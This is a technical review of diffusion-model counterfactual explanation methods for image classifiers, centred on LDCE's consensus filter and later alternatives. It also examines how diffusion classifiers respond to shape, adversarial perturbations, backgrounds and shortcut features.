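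The target classifier for CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, predicted whether a person was smiling and whether they looked old. DiME and ACE used diffusion models trained on these faces, while LDCE used Stable Diffusion.

| Method | Smile: flip rate | Smile: sFID | Smile: COUT (higher is better) | Age: flip rate | Age: sFID | Age: COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.0% | 27.7 | 0.650 | 97.0% | 27.8 | 0.562 |
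| ACE, L1, before inpainting | 95.7% | 36.8 | 0.472 | 98.7% | 38.0 | 0.455 |
| ACE, L1, complete | 95.0% | 20.2 | 0.550 | 95.0% | 21.7 | 0.398 |
| LDCE, text | 93.0% | 25.5 | 0.605 | 98.2% | 25.3 | 0.576 |

LDCE is competitive here without special training on portraits, which is good evidence that the method carries over to new kinds of images. But this is poor evidence that the filter helps, because the published results use a 90° threshold, which removes a gradient only if it would lower the class's probability under the implicit classifier.

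The preprint used 55° on the same task, as does the command on Farid and colleagues' code page. Its smile results had an sFID of 25.8 and a COUT of 0.343. The looser filter came with almost no loss of realism and a much stronger effect on the classifier. The starting noise level and the weights also changed, so the threshold may not fully explain the difference. Still, there is little sign that a strict filter helps on faces.

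LDCE is also faster than DVCE and ACE. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, its text version took 156 seconds for a batch of four explanations (39 seconds each), and DVCE took 210 (about 53 each). ACE took 184 seconds for a single explanation. Farid and colleagues still consider LDCE too slow for interactive use.

### Three errors in ResNet-50

An explanation is most useful if it reveals a mistake that someone can then confirm without it. Farid and colleagues took photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified and used LDCE to change each one until the classifier gave the right answer. They then looked at what had changed and formed three hypotheses:

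- ResNet-50 misses young bald eagles because they lack the white head and tail of an adult.
- It takes painted wooden spoons for maracas.
- It confuses sandals that have closed toes with running shoes.

To test these, they first tried to generate pictures with InstructPix2Pix, but it often failed to follow the instructions, so they collected 50 real photographs from the internet for each case. ResNet-50 misclassified 88% of the eagles, 74% of the spoons and 48% of the sandals.

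They partly corrected the errors by retraining the last layer of the network on the ImageNet training set and half of the new photographs. On the other half, error rates fell by 40%, 32% and 16%. These are probably percentage points, since each test set had 25 photographs, which makes each one worth 4 points. That would mean 10, 8 and 4 fewer mistakes. Overall accuracy on ImageNet rose by about 0.2%.

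These tests used real photographs, so the errors could not have come from the filter or the diffusion model. All three explanations had pointed to a real weakness. Farid and colleagues report only these three cases, so it is unknown how often LDCE suggests a weakness that isn't there.

Farid and colleagues ran a similar check on faces. LDCE had tended to add glasses when making people look older and remove them when making people look younger, so they used InstructPix2Pix to add glasses to portraits of 50 young people and remove them from portraits of 50 old people. The classifier's output moved by 7.6% towards "old" in the first group and by 8.7% towards "young" in the second. This suggests that the classifier responds to glasses, though adding or removing them wouldn't usually be enough to change its prediction.

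### Does the filter distort the explanation?

Farid and colleagues criticise DVCE for mixing in features from a second classifier, but their own filter also uses information from outside the target classifier. In the published version, they acknowledge that the filter can suppress part of the target classifier's signal, but say that it can't add features, unlike DVCE's robust classifier. They also compare images made with and without the filter, and conclude that the target classifier remains the main cause of the changes.

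At each position, $\tilde g$ is either zero or equal to the target classifier's gradient, so a small step along $\tilde g$ always raises the target classifier's confidence. Across many positions, however, keeping some values and zeroing the rest can create a direction that wasn't there before. Similarly, if a thousand people guess at random and someone publishes only the guesses that match their own, the published guesses will show agreement that the full set didn't have.

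Suppose the target classifier's gradients were pure noise, with equal lengths and directions unrelated to the prediction difference $\Delta\epsilon$. With a 50° threshold in four dimensions, the filter would keep 12.1% of them, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79 to $\Delta\epsilon$. If $\Delta\epsilon$ also had the same length everywhere, the similarity over the whole latent would be 0.27, compared with typically about 0.02 without the filter. The filtered noise would therefore move the image towards whatever the diffusion model associates with the class.

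The rescaling in the last step makes this push stronger. LDCE always gives $\tilde g$ the same total length, however little of the gradient passes the filter. If 12.1% of the positions pass, each one counts for 2.9 times as much as it would without the filter. Suppressing one feature therefore amplifies the others.

The calculation is an extreme case, because a trained classifier's gradient contains real information about the class, and an image made from pure noise would rarely change the classifier's answer. But the adversarial part of an ordinary gradient may behave much like noise, and the filter would then keep whichever pieces happen to look like the class. Väth and colleagues applied their untrained network to DVCE before LDCE existed, and applying it to LDCE would be a good test of how much this matters.

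The filtered gradient may also point further from the original than DVCE's mixture does. If filtering keeps 12.1% of the squared length, the angle between $g$ and $\tilde g$ is 70°. It would have to keep at least 75% to stay within DVCE's 30°. Farid and colleagues don't report the share kept. A large angle isn't a fault if the removed part was adversarial, but it does mean that "only selecting" doesn't guarantee staying close to the target classifier.

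Suppression is a more serious problem when the classifier relies on something that the diffusion model doesn't connect with the class. Augustin and colleagues found that when DVCE edits a picture to look more like a "white shark" to a classifier, it sometimes adds the bars of a cage, because many ImageNet photographs of sharks show a diver's cage. A class-conditional diffusion model trained on ImageNet has probably learned the same association, so the filter would keep the bars. A text-conditional model trained on other pictures might not have learned it, and the filter would then remove the bars and hide a flaw that the developer needs to see.

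Farid and colleagues recommend generating several explanations with different random noise, since a feature that the filter suppresses in one may survive in another. This helps when a feature disappears by chance, but much less with the shark cage, because the same diffusion model determines what belongs to the class in every explanation.

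## Later counterfactual methods that keep, change or drop the filter

LDCE's consensus filter keeps a target classifier's gradient only where it points in roughly the same direction as the prediction difference. Two later methods kept this filter, one applying it to scanned documents and the other using it after narrowing the gradient to a few learned features. Most other methods dropped the filter and rely mainly on a mask, so they control where the image changes more than the direction of the change.

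### The filter on scanned documents

*DocVCE* explains classifiers that sort scanned pages into types such as letter, memo and scientific article. It uses the filter as LDCE does, one latent position at a time with a threshold of 45°, but adds fresh noise at each sampling step, whereas LDCE's steps are deterministic.

The program then refines the finished page by dividing it into quarters and restoring the original content of each in turn. If the classifier still gives the new answer with nearly the same confidence, the original content stays. Otherwise the program divides that quarter again, down to squares of 16 by 16 pixels.

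When *DocVCE* ran LDCE on documents, the results often contained artefacts that real pages lack, even with the filter on. The new sampler alone cut the average sFID from 45.9 to 25.5 on Tobacco3482 and from 34.2 to 22.9 on DocLayNet, but raised it slightly on the much larger RVL-CDIP. The paper attributes the reductions to fresh noise, which it says helps the diffusion model recover after each push from the classifier.

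The filtered changes also spread over the whole page. In one example, turning a letter into a memo changed the title, the header and the signature, but refinement showed that the new header alone was enough to change the classifier's prediction. The diffusion model probably associates all three changes with memos, so the filter kept them. Agreement with $\Delta\epsilon$ can show that a change is typical of the new class, but not that it is needed to change the prediction.

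Refinement has the opposite weakness. It removes changes the classifier doesn't need, but would keep an adversarial patch if the classifier needed it. It also lowers confidence. The paper says that every drop stays below its limit of 10 percentage points, but its table shows average confidence falling from 88.0% to 69.0% for ResNet-50 on DocLayNet.

The paper varies the starting noise, the guidance scale and the weights, but never switches the filter off. Its only evidence for the filter is a remark that unfiltered guidance produced adversarial changes in preliminary experiments.

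### Choosing concepts before filtering

LDCE can change many features at once, which makes it hard to see which of them mattered. Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid (2024), in *CoLa-DCE*, address this by changing the gradient before it reaches the filter:

1. Find the reference photograph that the classifier represents most similarly but labels differently. Its label becomes the target.
2. In one layer of the classifier, rank the channels by the size of their gradient towards the target, and keep the top $k$ (20 in the main test). Each channel counts as one concept.
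3. Set the gradient to zero in all other channels and, optionally, in places where the chosen concepts matter little. Pass the rest back to the latent.
4. Run LDCE with this reduced gradient, including the filter.

The implicit classifier serves only as the filter's reference, as in LDCE, and doesn't help choose the concepts. But $\Delta\epsilon$ reflects the whole target class rather than the chosen concepts. If the classifier relies on a feature that the diffusion model doesn't associate with that class, the filter will block the feature even if it is selected as a concept.

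Motzkus and colleagues argue that adversarial changes are unlikely because an adversarial signal would have to appear in the gradients of both models and remain after decoding. They don't test this, and some random gradients pass the filter by chance. They also concede that a classifier and a diffusion model trained on the same pictures could learn the same shortcuts.

The paper reports that lifting the concept restriction for the last 50 generation steps makes the classifier switch to the new answer more often, without any visible change in content. It attributes this to sharper edges and similar refinements. The result is a reason for doubt, because adversarial changes would have the same effect, and the filter was still on during those steps.

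The scores depend mostly on the choice of target. With a VGG-16 classifier, choosing nearer targets raised plain LDCE's flip rate from 85.1% to 95.6% and lowered its FID from 55.5 to 45.6. Adding the concepts lowered FID only slightly more, to 44.4, and cut the flip rate to 82.1%. The pattern was similar for the other two classifiers. An easier target can therefore recover most of the roughly 14 points of flip rate that LDCE's text version lost when the filter was added in Farid and colleagues' test.

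### Pruning the gradient by region

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) replaces the prediction difference with a ScoreCAM heatmap, which shows the regions that support a given label in the target classifier. The mask consists of the positions where the heatmap for the original label exceeds 0.5.

To protect the background, the method first fits the decoder and the background latent to the photograph over 500 steps. Then, in each round, it adds a little noise to the latent and denoises it under a prompt for the new class. It computes the classifier's gradient, sets it to zero outside the mask and updates the latent.

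A mask makes invisible changes less effective. In the earlier example of a 256 by 256 image, changing every number by 0.005 raised the log odds by 9.8. If the mask leaves only a tenth of the image free, the same step raises them by 0.98. Reaching 9.8 would then take steps of 0.05, a twentieth of the brightness range, which a viewer might notice, though the change can still be meaningless.

Luu and colleagues prove that the pruned gradient always lies within 90° of the full one, so a small step still moves towards the new label. The same is true of the consensus filter, but this property doesn't show that the part left after filtering has any meaning.

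The diffusion model therefore has to supply the meaning, and it receives the name of the new class in every round. Luu and colleagues criticise DVCE because its second classifier can obscure what the target classifier contributed, but their own prompt could also obscure this.

The mask also limits what an explanation can show, because it is based on the evidence for the original label. For example, the bars of a shark cage could not appear beside the animal unless the map covered that area. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 made the changes sparser but lowered the flip rate from 100% to 95% on 100 images.

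### Searching among the images a generator can make

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) leaves the gradient unfiltered but applies it to different variables, the inputs to Stable Diffusion. These are the starting latent and the embeddings of the prompt and the empty prompt, with separate embeddings for each step. The method runs the whole deterministic sampler, passes the finished image to the classifier and backpropagates the gradient through every step.

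The search starts from a null-text inversion of the photograph, with the new class name swapped into an automatically generated caption. A segmentation network outlines the object, and a penalty discourages changes outside it.

The prediction difference still shapes each sampling step through guidance. But the optimiser can now change both the conditional and the unconditional prediction, so their difference is no longer an independent check on the classifier. As a safeguard, the method relies on the sampler to turn the adjusted inputs into a natural picture. No test on other networks shows how often this safeguard fails.

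In a user study, people rated 76.0% of DiG-IN's images realistic, compared with 40.4% of DVCE's. They preferred DiG-IN's image in 59.5% of cases and DVCE's in 18.1%. These ratings don't show that the target classifier caused the changes, because the swapped class name adds features of the new class before the classifier has any influence.

A test of spurious features is more informative. The researchers edited photographs of a fireboat and an alligator to strengthen a feature that an ImageNet classifier associates with great white sharks. The edits changed the surface of the water and added no shark, but the classifier labeled the images "great white shark". A consensus filter could have hidden this flaw, as with the bars of the shark cage.

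### Letting the difference drive the change

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles that the prediction difference and the classifier's gradient have in LDCE. It uses the difference to make the change and the gradient only to mark where the change may happen.

C-VCE is a diffusion model with a layer that estimates attributes such as "smiling" or "young" from the noisy latent. The unconditional prediction uses these estimates, while the conditional prediction uses a list of attributes that the user has edited, for example by switching "smiling" from 0 to 1. Ordinary guidance amplifies the difference between the two predictions. Wherever the classifier's gradient is below a tenth of its maximum, the method replaces the noise prediction with one that leads back to the photograph.

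This prevents an adversarial gradient from directly altering the image. But the classifier's gradient also doesn't affect what changes inside the mask, so the result shows what the diffusion model associates with an attribute. The edited list contains only zeros and ones, while the estimates are probabilities, so the difference may also change attributes the user didn't edit.

On CelebA portraits, C-VCE changed pixels about 31% less on average than a latent version of DVCE. Its flip rate was 97.9%, compared with 99.8% for the latent DVCE, and its sFID was about the same. When the task was to add beards to women, a rare combination in the dataset, the flip rate was 74.8% for the latent DVCE and 1.3% for C-VCE.

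C-VCE does not add beards to women, which Oueslati and colleagues present as consistency with the data. This is a drawback for an explanation, because the classifier did accept beards on women and C-VCE could not show that.

### Comparing the gradient with the flow

Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, still test the direction of the classifier's gradient, but against a different reference. They use a latent flow model without any condition. Its velocity $v$ points from the noisy latent towards a natural image, and $u$, the negative gradient of the classifier's loss, points towards the new class. When the two conflict, CLEAR splits $u$ into a part along $v$ and a part at right angles to it, and weakens only the first:

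$$\hat u=u_\perp+(1-\beta)\,u_\parallel,\qquad \beta=\min\!\left(1,\frac{-\cos(u,v)}{0.5}\right)$$

At an angle of 100°, for example, $\beta$ is 0.35, so CLEAR removes 35% of the opposing part. It removes all of that part at 120° or more and leaves $u$ unchanged at 90° or less.

Zeng and colleagues object that LDCE compares two classification signals and keeps or discards whole positions, without relating the gradient to the generator's current direction. The objection is accurate, but LDCE's prediction difference contains information about the requested class that CLEAR's unconditional velocity lacks. CLEAR's rule can stop the classifier from working against the denoising, but it can't distinguish a class feature such as a white head from a meaningless pattern.

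The rule would barely change random adversarial noise, because the latent has 4,096 numbers and a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with the velocity. On real tasks, CLEAR kept between 83% and 89% of the opposing part on average. That corresponds to an average cosine of about −0.06 to −0.08, so the opposing part would be less than 1% of the gradient's squared length.

CLEAR also uses a mask. It takes the regions that most support the new class according to Grad-CAM, another heatmap method, and updates them throughout generation. At the end it copies the original pixels back everywhere else. The ablation on smiles tests the parts separately:

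| Version of CLEAR | FID (lower is better) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.18 | 99.6% |
| Keeps all of the opposing part | 4.47 | 99.7% |
| Removes all of the opposing part | 3.66 | 95.6% |
| No mask on the latent updates | 6.42 | 92.8% |
| Classifier receives the unmasked picture | 9.74 | 99.6% |

The masks matter more than the treatment of the gradient's direction. Surprisingly, such a small correction to the direction halves FID, but the ablation covers only this one task.

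Another, more practical reason to drop the consensus filter is that it needs a diffusion model that can make predictions for the target class. CLEAR's model of faces is unconditional, so it can't supply the difference between conditional and unconditional predictions. Two months before CLEAR, *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) had left LDCE out of its comparisons because LDCE needs conditioning beyond the target classifier. FiRe repeatedly refines the image at one noise level, inside masks made from the classifier's gradients. One of its tasks is removing pacemakers from chest X-rays, which a general text-to-image model may handle poorly.

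### Comparisons with LDCE

In the table, each pair of values gives LDCE's result first and the other method's second. The document rows are averages over three classifiers, and the ImageNet rows marked "three pairs" are averages over zebra/sorrel horse, cheetah/cougar and Egyptian cat/Persian cat. Lower is better for sFID, FID, LPIPS and L1. S³ and face similarity are higher when the result is closer to the original.

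| Method | Images and classifier | Flip rate | sFID, or FID where marked | Closeness to the original | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVCE, sampler only | RVL-CDIP | 89.1% → 94.1% | 9.0 → 9.9 | LPIPS 0.11 → 0.15 | – |
| DocVCE, sampler only | Tobacco3482 | 89.2% → 92.1% | 45.9 → 25.5 | LPIPS 0.25 → 0.24 | – |
| DocVCE, sampler only | DocLayNet | 98.3% → 94.8% | 34.2 → 22.9 | LPIPS 0.15 → 0.17 | – |
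| DocVCE, complete | RVL-CDIP | 89.1% → 94.1% | 9.0 → 3.8 | LPIPS 0.11 → 0.04 | – |
| DocVCE, complete | Tobacco3482 | 89.2% → 92.1% | 45.9 → 17.1 | LPIPS 0.25 → 0.08 | – |
| DocVCE, complete | DocLayNet | 98.3% → 94.8% | 34.2 → 12.1 | LPIPS 0.15 → 0.08 | – |
| CoLa-DCE | ImageNet, VGG-16 | 85.1% → 82.1% | FID 55.5 → 44.4 | L1 12,458 → 13,915 | 39 → 58 |
| CoLa-DCE | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 84.6% → 84.6% | FID 55.9 → 44.9 | L1 12,518 → 13,933 | 39 → 58 |
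| CoLa-DCE | ImageNet, ViT | 83.3% → 84.7% | FID 59.5 → 53.2 | L1 12,533 → 14,003 | 39 → 58 |
| Gradient pruning | ImageNet, three pairs, ResNet-50 | 92.7% → 99.5% | 128.9 → 81.9 | S³ 0.64 → 0.92 | 39 → 150 |
| Gradient pruning | Faces, smile, VGG-16 | – | 25.8 → 24.9 | Face similarity 0.76 → 0.90 | – |
| Gradient pruning | Faces, age, VGG-16 | – | 25.6 → 31.6 | Face similarity 0.73 → 0.96 | – |
| CLEAR | ImageNet, three pairs, ResNet-50 | 92.7% → 100.0% | 128.9 → 36.3 | S³ 0.64 → 0.97 | – |
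| CLEAR | Faces, smile, DenseNet-121 | – → 99.6% | 25.8 → 17.4 | Face similarity 0.76 → 0.94 | Faster on the same GPU |
| CLEAR | Faces, age, DenseNet-121 | – → 100.0% | 25.6 → 19.0 | Face similarity 0.73 → 0.91 | – |

The DocVCE rows give the fairest comparison with LDCE, because DocVCE reran LDCE on the same documents and classifiers. The CoLa-DCE rows also use a fresh run of LDCE, but the two methods had different target classes. Motzkus and colleagues set the distance parameter to only 0.01, which may be why CoLa-DCE's images were further from the originals.

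Luu and colleagues did not compare their method with LDCE, but Zeng and colleagues did in *CLEAR*. Their ImageNet figures for LDCE match those in the LDCE preprint and were probably copied from it. Scores for the same method can differ widely between papers. For zebras and sorrel horses, DVCE has an FID of 33.1 in *CLEAR* and 124.9 in Luu and colleagues' paper, which used a different target classifier. Part of LDCE's large deficit on ImageNet may therefore come from the test set-up.

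The times are also hard to compare because the hardware and image sizes differ. LDCE took its 39 seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card, and CoLa-DCE took its 58 on an RTX A5000. Gradient pruning took its 150 seconds on a much faster A100, but its images were 512 by 512 pixels instead of 256 by 256.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the consensus filter. DocVCE and CoLa-DCE use it in every row of their results, including the LDCE rows. The other methods also differ from LDCE in their generator, mask or starting point, so their better scores don't show that the filter caused LDCE's worse ones. The comparison by Farid and colleagues, with the filter on and off, is still the only direct test.

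*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) reports a better measure of success, the non-adversarial flip rate, which is meant to exclude flips caused by adversarial changes. With a ResNet-18 on the Square dataset, this rate was 6.0% for DiME, 0% for ACE and 36.0% for the best method tested. On smiles, DiME and ACE had both reached ordinary flip rates of at least 95%. The tasks differ, but the gap suggests that an ordinary flip rate can be weak evidence of a meaningful change. LDCE was not tested.

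## What the implicit classifier responds to

Edit masks, guided edits and consensus filters all depend on the prediction difference following the meaning of a prompt. This can fail in two ways, both of which researchers call "spurious". The difference can respond to adversarial changes that a person can't see, or to visible features that often appear with a class but aren't part of it, such as the water around a duck. A model that resists adversarial changes can still respond to these accompanying features.

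Much of the evidence comes from experiments that use diffusion models as classifiers. These experiments test Ho and Salimans' warning that a classifier derived from a generative model by Bayes' rule might be inaccurate.

### Turning a diffusion model into a classifier

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, classify a photograph by comparing how well the model predicts noise under each label:

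1. Add random noise to the photograph at a random level.
2. Predict the noise once under every candidate label.
3. Record the squared error of each prediction.
4. Repeat with many draws of noise, and choose the label with the lowest average error.

The method needs no extra training. With suitable weights for the noise levels, the negative of the average error is a lower bound on $\log p(x_0\mid c)$, up to a constant. If all labels are equally common, the label with the highest likelihood is also the most probable given the image, by Bayes' rule. The errors vary much more between noise draws than between labels, so the method uses the same draws for every label.

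A class-conditional diffusion model reached 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet this way. Ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs reached 77.7% (ResNet-101) and 81.2% (ViT-B/16). Stable Diffusion 2.0, with class names as prompts, reached 61.4%, compared with 58.2% for a small version of CLIP and 76.8% for the large OpenCLIP. Stable Diffusion took about 1,000 seconds to classify each photograph.

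With a single noise level, the method recognised pet breeds best near level 500 of 1,000, where DiffEdit also computes its masks. Weighting the noise levels according to the likelihood bound, as the theory prescribes, lowered ImageNet accuracy from 79.1% to 74.0%.

The diffusion classifier did especially well on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, with 30.2% accuracy against 20.8% for the best ordinary classifier in the comparison. Part of this advantage may arise because the set's creators chose photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. On two other sets of unfamiliar photographs, the diffusion classifier did no better than expected from its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet.

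### Shape bias and resistance to attack

*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tested whether such classifiers rely on shape or texture, using pictures in which the two conflict, such as a dog with the texture of clocks. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture.

| Classifier | Shape bias | Average accuracy on 17 sets of unusual pictures |
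|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% |
| ViT-22B, a very large ordinary classifier | 87% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with added noise | 78% | 43% |

People averaged 96% on shape bias, so the diffusion models came close to human behaviour. Noise may help explain this, because it hides fine texture before it hides outlines. Adding it to an ordinary network raised that network's shape bias from 21% to 78% (last row). Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because Parti, a text-to-image model that doesn't use diffusion, had a shape bias of 92%. A preference for shape also doesn't guarantee better recognition, since the ordinary network's accuracy on unusual pictures fell when noise was added.

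If noise causes much of the preference for shape, a prediction difference taken at low noise may not show the same preference. An editor therefore can't assume that the difference reflects shape at every step. All three generative models were also much worse than people at recognising rotated objects.

Adversarial attacks are a more direct test. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) attacked a diffusion classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. The classifier still classified 75.67% of the images correctly, 4.77 percentage points more than the best classifier trained to resist such attacks. Its lead over classifiers trained this way exceeded 30 points under kinds of attack that were not used in their training. *Your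 Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) explains that diffusion classifiers can handle unfamiliar attacks because they don't depend on adversarial training examples.

The 75.67% figure comes from a method that first moves the image towards higher likelihood and then classifies it. Chen, Dong and colleagues added the first step because a trained model's likelihoods can be inaccurate. They also show that an optimal diffusion model would completely resist all the usual attacks, but that model has the lowest possible error on the test images as well as the training images.

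They also attacked DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it again before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. A stronger attack cut its accuracy from 71.29% to 44.53%. Enough of the adversarial pattern survived the denoising to fool the classifier, although the attack never made the diffusion model produce a picture of another class. ACE relies on similar denoising to keep its counterfactual images meaningful, so some of its changes could be adversarial for the same reason.

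These results are encouraging for the consensus filter but indirect. An attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's error score by backpropagating through the network, whereas the prediction difference is one network output minus another. With an exact model, the gradient and the difference would reflect the same probabilities, but in a trained network one can be reliable when the other is not.

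### Why accurate classification does not prove a good gradient

A classifier only has to rank the labels correctly, whereas an editor uses the prediction difference at every position. Suppose the unconditional prediction is exact, and let $d$ be the ideal prediction difference for a label. If the network's difference is $\Delta\epsilon$, then on images with that label, the label lowers the squared error on average by

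$$2\,d\cdot\Delta\epsilon-\|\Delta\epsilon\|^2$$

This is a single number for the whole picture, and very different vectors can produce the same number. Suppose the ideal difference is 0.2 at each of two positions, such as a dog's muzzle and its ears.

| Network's difference at the muzzle | Network's difference at the ears | Average reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0800 |
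| 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.0400 |
| 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.0075 |

The last network's difference is in the wrong direction at the ears, but the correct label still lowers the error. If the other labels raise the error, this network classifies the picture correctly. But an edit that followed the difference would make the ears less like a dog's.

The test also can't detect errors in the unconditional prediction. Choosing between labels requires only the conditional predictions, so the unconditional one could be badly wrong without changing any answer. Its errors would still affect the ordinary prediction difference, which is computed by subtracting it.

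### Features that accompany a class

In some tests, diffusion classifiers rely less than ordinary classifiers on features that often accompany a class but don't define it. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained both kinds from scratch on datasets where such features are a known shortcut. In Waterbirds, for example, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men.

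The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as water birds on land, or on data from new sources. The middle column has the best result from three methods designed to counter shortcuts.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | Best method against shortcuts | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
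| FMoW (satellite images) | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier is a diffusion model for the images and a language model for the comments. On the comments, its overall accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for the ordinary classifier.

Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the advantage to what each kind of model has to learn. Once an ordinary classifier can label most training pictures by their backgrounds, its error is small, so further training does little to teach it about birds. A generative model is trained to model the whole picture, so it learns both the bird and the background. It can then give more weight to whichever predicts the label more reliably.

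That helps with classification, but the model has also learned the background, so an edit can add it. A simplified dataset from the same paper lets us calculate how much of it an edit would add. Each example has a core feature and an accompanying feature. The core feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The accompanying feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the class 90% of the time.

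The generative classifier in their test was linear discriminant analysis, which treats each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and a shared covariance. Treating the features the same way, and adding Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$, gives the gradient of $\log p(c\mid x_t)$ for each feature. It is proportional to the distance between the class means divided by the noisy variance:

$$\frac{2}{0.0225+\sigma^2}\ \text{(core)},\qquad \frac{1.6}{0.36+\sigma^2}\ \text{(accompanying)}$$

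| Noise $\sigma$ | Accompanying component as a share of the core component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 79% |

On a clean example, the core feature is so reliable that the classifier barely uses the accompanying feature. Under heavy noise, it can barely detect either feature, and the label then moves the estimate towards the average member of the class, including the usual background. As with background brightness in the earlier example, better training would not remove this component. Prism-Edit builds its map at noise levels at least as high as the one in the last row.

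Li, Kumar and Pathak's generative classifier lost its advantage when they raised the core feature's standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.6. It then did worse than ordinary logistic regression, even on the examples where the shortcut fails.

### When the background decides

Results for large pre-trained models are less favourable. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 2 with an OpenCLIP model that has the same text encoder. The study used photographs from 20 ImageNet classes and changed only the backgrounds.

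| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Regenerated from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Regenerated from a caption | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Altered in colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Altered in texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

A background made from the class name raised the diffusion classifier's accuracy, while altering colours or textures lowered it by 15 to 19 percentage points. Fathi and colleagues describe OpenCLIP's drop as about 2 points, but their results show drops of 5.5 points for colour and 7.4 for texture, which are still less than half the diffusion classifier's.

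Maps of the difference between the model's reconstruction and the photograph showed more error in the background than on the object at every noise level. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures, because a cluttered background is hard to reconstruct under any label, and an error that all labels share doesn't affect the choice between them.

These results are compatible with the good scores on Waterbirds. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained their models on Waterbirds itself and compared them with ordinary classifiers that had learned a strong shortcut. Stable Diffusion learned from captioned pictures in general, and OpenCLIP is a stronger competitor than those classifiers.

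Another weakness of the diffusion classifier is that it sums squared error over all positions, so a large object can outweigh a smaller one that the caption misnames. In one test, the classifier had to reject captions that misnamed one object in pictures of several objects, one much larger than the rest. It was right 95.3% of the time when the misnamed object was the largest and the correct caption named it first, but only 58.5% of the time when the misnamed object was smaller and the largest was named last. OpenCLIP scored 99.7% and 76.8% in the same two cases. A prediction difference used position by position does not have this weakness.

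The tests of colour and shape matter more for editing. With the prompt "a purple carrot and another object", the model's attention to the word "carrot" moved to an eggplant in the same picture. In a picture of a table and a round clock, the prompt "a square table and another object" put square forms on the clock and left the table nearly unchanged. Without the word "square", the clock stayed as it was. The model had responded to the right attribute but applied it to the wrong object, so an edit mask made from the same signal could select the wrong object.

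Fathi and colleagues saw these wrong pairings at noise levels above about 600 out of 1,000, and they were worst near 800. The model made fewer of them when the objects had unusual colours, probably because it could no longer rely on typical colours, such as orange for carrots. A smaller set of tests on Stable Diffusion 3, a flow model with a different architecture, showed the same general pattern.

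### The tench and the angler

The tench is a freshwater fish and one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated random pictures of tench with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. They don't give a count, but most of the pictures also contained an angler, even though the class label names only the fish.

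Their method, CLARID, tries to separate the fish from what comes with it:

1. Invert a photograph to a fairly high noise level, with its class label as the condition.
2. Find the directions in which a small change to the noisy latent alters the network's internal features most.
3. Remove the latent's components along the strongest of these directions.
4. Denoise the result under the same label, with guidance.

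If the columns of $V_k$ are the $k$ strongest directions, the new latent is

$$\tilde x_t=x_t-V_kV_k^{\mathsf T}x_t$$

Xu and colleagues remove the directions with the largest effect because they found that, with the label on throughout, moving along these directions changed the angler and the background while the fish stayed nearly the same. They choose $k$ separately for each photograph, at the point where further directions add little.

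To choose the noise level, they began generating pictures without a label and added the label partway through. They looked for the point at which adding it any earlier no longer helped classifiers recognise the class. At noise levels above that point, the label has little effect on the result.

The resulting pictures show the class with much less around it. The researchers tested the pictures by using them, along with the diffusion model's features for them, to help train an ordinary ResNet-50. They made one picture for every ten training photographs. For comparison, they trained another network the same way with pictures made using ordinary guidance.

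| ImageNet test | No diffusion model | Ordinary guidance | CLARID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 75.9% | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| Under a standard adversarial attack (PGD) | 15.6% | 20.8% | 21.9% |
| Objects on random backgrounds | 81.1% | 82.6% | 83.6% |
| Objects with the background removed | 87.6% | 87.8% | 88.5% |

Ordinary guidance gave 5.2 of the 6.3 points gained against attacks, so most of that gain came from the training procedure that the last two columns share. Using a diffusion model alone was not enough, since a network that learned from the diffusion model's features for the original photographs reached only 15.7%. CLARID's contribution is clearer on backgrounds, where it added 1.0 point to the 1.5 from ordinary guidance. These gains are modest, but they suggest that the method removes some accompanying content.

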